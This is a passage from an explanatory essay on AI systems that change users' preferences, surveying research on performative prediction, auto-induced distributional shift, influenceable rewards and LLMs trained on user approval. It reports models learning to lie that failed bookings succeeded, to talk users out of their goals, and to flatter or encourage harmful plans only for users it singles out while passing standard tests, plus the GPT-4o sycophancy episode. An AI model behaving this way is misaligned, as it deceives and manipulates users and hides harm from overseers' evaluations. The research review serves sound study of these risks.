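Suppose an app's messages would eventually lower users' average standard from 5 to 2, δ is 0.25, and average circumstances stay at 6.

| Months of use | Average standard | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 4.25 | 6.75 |
| 2 | 3.69 | 7.31 |
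| 6 | 2.53 | 8.47 |
| 12 | 2.10 | 8.90 |

The developer hasn't changed the app during the year. If she had tested it for a month, she would have found a quarter of its eventual effect.

Memory also makes retraining less reliable. In Brown and colleagues' theorem, the sensitivity ε limits how strongly this month's outcomes can depend on the model and on last month's outcomes. Retraining converges if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1. For squared error, this condition requires ε to be below 0.5, compared with 1 without memory.

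They show why with an example in which the outcome equals 1 + ε × (last outcome) + ε × (forecast). Retraining sets the forecast equal to the last outcome, so the two effects add up, and each change in the forecast is 2ε times the one before. If ε is 0.6, each change is 20% larger than the last.

A developer could instead wait until people have stopped changing before refitting the model. Brown and colleagues tried this on simulated loan applicants in three groups that reacted at different speeds. When reactions were not too strong, waiting took fewer refits, but refitting every round always took less time overall. In the example with standards, the developer would have to wait about a year for the average answer to come within a tenth of a point of its final value.

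The goal of retraining is what Brown and colleagues call a stable pair, which consists of a population that the model no longer changes and a model that fits that population best. Here the app would end up correctly forecasting a 9 for people whose lives are no better than when they answered 6.

They admit that there is no clear way to check in practice whether a fixed transition map exists, so the theorem applies only if people respond in this way. Farina and Perdomo drop that assumption and let the data depend on the whole history of models, as it might on a music platform. They call a sequence of models stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data the sequence produced. A platform that slowly taught its listeners to like predictable songs could pass this test, because the test doesn't consider how their tastes would otherwise have developed.

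### Selecting models that change their users

In the drift example, the change in people was a side effect, but training can also favour models because they change people. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when this happens. They call an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the learner doesn't act on it, and they wanted to know what makes the learner start acting on it.

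In one test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if the model forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict, so the model can improve its later score by making a worse forecast now.

Models trained in the ordinary way almost never made the bad forecast. Krueger and colleagues then trained many models at once and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In large populations, the models often learned to make the bad forecast, even though the scoring hadn't changed. The company that kept the most accurate of its twenty mood apps was using a crude form of the same selection.

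Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who didn't like what they saw came back less often. Over 20 pairs of runs, copying the best models raised accuracy faster, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. This extra drift appeared only in models that were more than 60% accurate, while less accurate models caused less drift than usual. The researchers built the users' changeability into the simulation, so it shows that copying the best models can increase drift, but not how changeable real readers are.

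They tried to fix this by repeatedly moving each copy to a different group of users, so that if a copy made its users more predictable, the next copy would benefit instead. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests but didn't work well in the news service.

Krueger and colleagues scored their models on accuracy, but scoring them on users' reported happiness could have the same effect. If one copy of the app lowered its users' standards in March, those users would report more happiness in April, and the developer would keep that copy.

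### Whose preferences should count?

The developer might hope to prevent this by choosing a better reward. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues examined her options. In their models, a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions at the time can affect how she judges an event, and the AI system can change all three.

The most natural target for a system to maximize is a person's happiness as they experience it at each moment. Carroll and colleagues give a counterexample in which a man named Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first one the system shows him scores −100 but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so every later one scores +100. After three, the total is +100, so a system that plans at least that far ahead does best by converting him.

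They prove a general version for cases where a person can be in one of two states and can't return from the second. If the second state brings a higher average reward in the long run, a system that looks far enough ahead will get the most reward by moving the person there, however much reward is lost at first. Suppose lowering the woman's standard reduced her happiness by ten points in total, spread over some unpleasant evenings. Daily answers of 9 instead of 6 would make up for that in four days.

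Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably help. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so a system that optimizes only one step ahead will choose it. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

They compared eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count, and found a flaw in each.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
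|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| The person's at the end | The system gains even more, because her earlier objections no longer count |
| The person's at the start | She can't outgrow a bad goal, and pursuing it may make her miserable |
| The person she would have become without the system | The system can't help her become wiser than that, and may still influence her badly |
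| The person's at each moment, if her preferences develop as they would have without the system | The system may be able to do hardly anything |
| The person's now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| One "correct" version of the person | Somebody has to choose that version, and pursuing its goals may still change her |
| Every version she might become, none of which may be worse off than without the system | Doing nothing may be the only option |

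Judging by the person's original preferences looks best for the woman. By her original standard of 5, better circumstances are worth a 7 and lowering her standard leaves her at 6, so the app would find her the choir. But the app would need to know her circumstances, and it has only her answers. After her standard has fallen to 2, an answer of 9 could equally come from circumstances of 9 judged by her old standard.

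Relying on people's original preferences also works badly when they change what they want, not just how much they want it. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user called Charlie. If he approves of his unhealthy habits of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Another character, Derek, longs to be a poet but will hate the life once he has it. A system based on his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

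Carroll and colleagues also point out that the mathematics of Bob's case can equally describe a change that most people would welcome. A system's rewards therefore aren't enough to tell whether it has made the woman content or resigned. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

### Language models trained on approval

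The most direct experiments use chatbots, because developers can train them on whether users liked a reply. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. The conversations started from about 128,000 prompts covering therapy, travel bookings, advice on risky choices, and politics.

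Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, and users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to claim falsely that the booking had gone through, which earned good ratings. It also learned to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. This lowers the standard the model has to meet, because a user who no longer wants the trip has no reason to complain about the failed booking.

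In the therapy conversations, some simulated users wanted approval for harmful plans such as taking drugs, and the model learned to give it. Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of users who rewarded such replies to 2%. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character, and it encouraged them while behaving properly with everyone else. This would barely change an average over all users, and the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no worse than before training.

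The remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking conversations it replaced the lies with more attempts to talk users out of travelling. Williams and colleagues also had a model trained on the therapy conversations write out its reasoning. It almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing. A developer therefore can't take a system's stated concern for its users as evidence that it helps them.

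All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues call some of the set-ups unrealistic. In the advice conversations, for example, users who made the harmful choice then had a good experience. The study shows what this kind of training can produce if some users reward the wrong things, but it doesn't measure how many real users do this.

A similar problem occurred in ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the product's main model, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this might have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

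### Rating advice before and after the outcome

A person who rates advice as soon as she gets it is partly forecasting how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence that forecast. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether delaying the rating would help. Using a language model as the rater, they trained one shopping chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulation of what happened next.

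Two hundred people then each used one of the two chatbots, assigned at random. Each person needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which products had it. They rated the chatbot out of 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether their product had the feature.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
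|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after deciding | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once buyers knew the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Buying an unsuitable product scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one. On average, people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings would have done better to buy nothing. Yet the two chatbots' first ratings were almost identical, so a company that looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

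The simulated outcomes can be somewhat inaccurate, as long as the chatbot's words can't influence the process that produces them. The chatbot then gains nothing by raising false hopes.

A wellbeing app could copy the idea by asking on Thursday how Tuesday's advice had worked out, which would penalise advice that merely sounded comforting. But Liang and colleagues fixed each shopper's requirement in advance, so no chatbot could persuade a buyer that she had never needed 8K. The woman's standard, by contrast, can fall between Tuesday and Thursday, and she will then rate the advice by the lower standard. Hindsight corrects false expectations, but the rating still comes from someone the app has already influenced.

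### Teenagers' accounts of their feeds

Recommendation feeds also act on guesses about how people feel, though companies mostly optimize them for attention rather than happiness. For *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health*, Winstone, Parsonage and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people aged 14 to 19 in the UK between March and September 2025. Participants brought screenshots of what TikTok or Instagram had recommended to them.

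Many participants described a loop between mood and recommendations. A 19-year-old said that when she felt low, she would pause on a few videos that matched her mood, "and then it just spirals". The loop could also be pleasant, when comforting videos led to more. Some said they kept seeing posts linked to past difficulties after their lives had improved.

Participants also described a gap between what held their attention and what they wanted. When an 18-year-old commented on videos he disliked, TikTok showed him more of them. He complained that "TikTok doesn't know that I'm commenting because I dislike it". Most participants had ways of managing their feeds, such as the "not interested" button, but found them slow and unreliable.

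Feeds may also affect people's standards. Participants talked about comparing themselves with others and unrealistic ideals of beauty. In the formula, a feed that raised the woman's standard from 5 to 7 would lower her answer from 6 to 4 without changing anything else in her life. A feed that earns money from attention could keep raising her standard as long as she kept watching.

These are people's own accounts, so they can't establish cause. Someone whose mood is already falling may linger on sad videos and then feel worse for other reasons. The participants also volunteered, and Winstone and colleagues didn't record their mental health. The interviews show that young people recognise such a loop in their own lives, but not how common or strong it is.

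### Are the changes in people large enough to matter?

Sceptics reply that when researchers measure the effect of deployed systems on people's preferences, it is often small. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months, and their political attitudes hardly changed. By contrast, Krueger and colleagues assumed that users change, Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers for Bob, and Williams and colleagues used simulated people.

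The reply is a strong objection to claims that apps can change people quickly, but a weaker one to claims that they change people slowly. Suppose an app lowers standards by 0.05 points a month, and ratings have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, as in Spathis and colleagues' data. With one rating per person, a one-month trial would need about 18,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. After two years at the same rate, the change would reach 1.2 points, and 32 people in each group would be enough. But the change might not continue, because standards may drift back when people talk to friends who don't use the app. Political attitudes may also be harder to change than a person's sense of whether her week was good enough.

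Settling this would take a trial that runs for at least a year and measures more than the answers people type into the app. It could randomly assign people to an app that learns to raise their answers or to one that only records them. At the end, an interviewer unconnected to the app would ask them to rate their own lives and the life of an invented person whose circumstances merit a 6. The researchers would separately record things like sleep, debts and time spent with friends.

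For the woman, the possible results would be as follows.

| What the app changed | Answer in the app | Answer to the interviewer | Rating of the invented life | Recorded circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 | 6 | Same |
| Her circumstances, by +1 | 7 | 7 | 6 | Better |
| Her standard, by −3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | Same |
| Only her answers in the app, by +1 | 7 | 6 | 6 | Same |

The invented life is useful because the app can't have improved it. If she now rates it higher, her standard must have fallen, or she is using the scale differently. The method assumes she judges other people's lives by the same standard as her own, so it would miss an app that lowered her expectations only for herself. To help detect that, researchers could offer people in both groups something they had wanted at the start, such as a place on a course, and see whether those using the app that learns were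 less likely to take it.

A fall in her standards would not show whether she had become content or resigned. Before the app had influenced anyone in the trial, the researchers could ask people which changes in themselves they would welcome and which they would want someone to stop.
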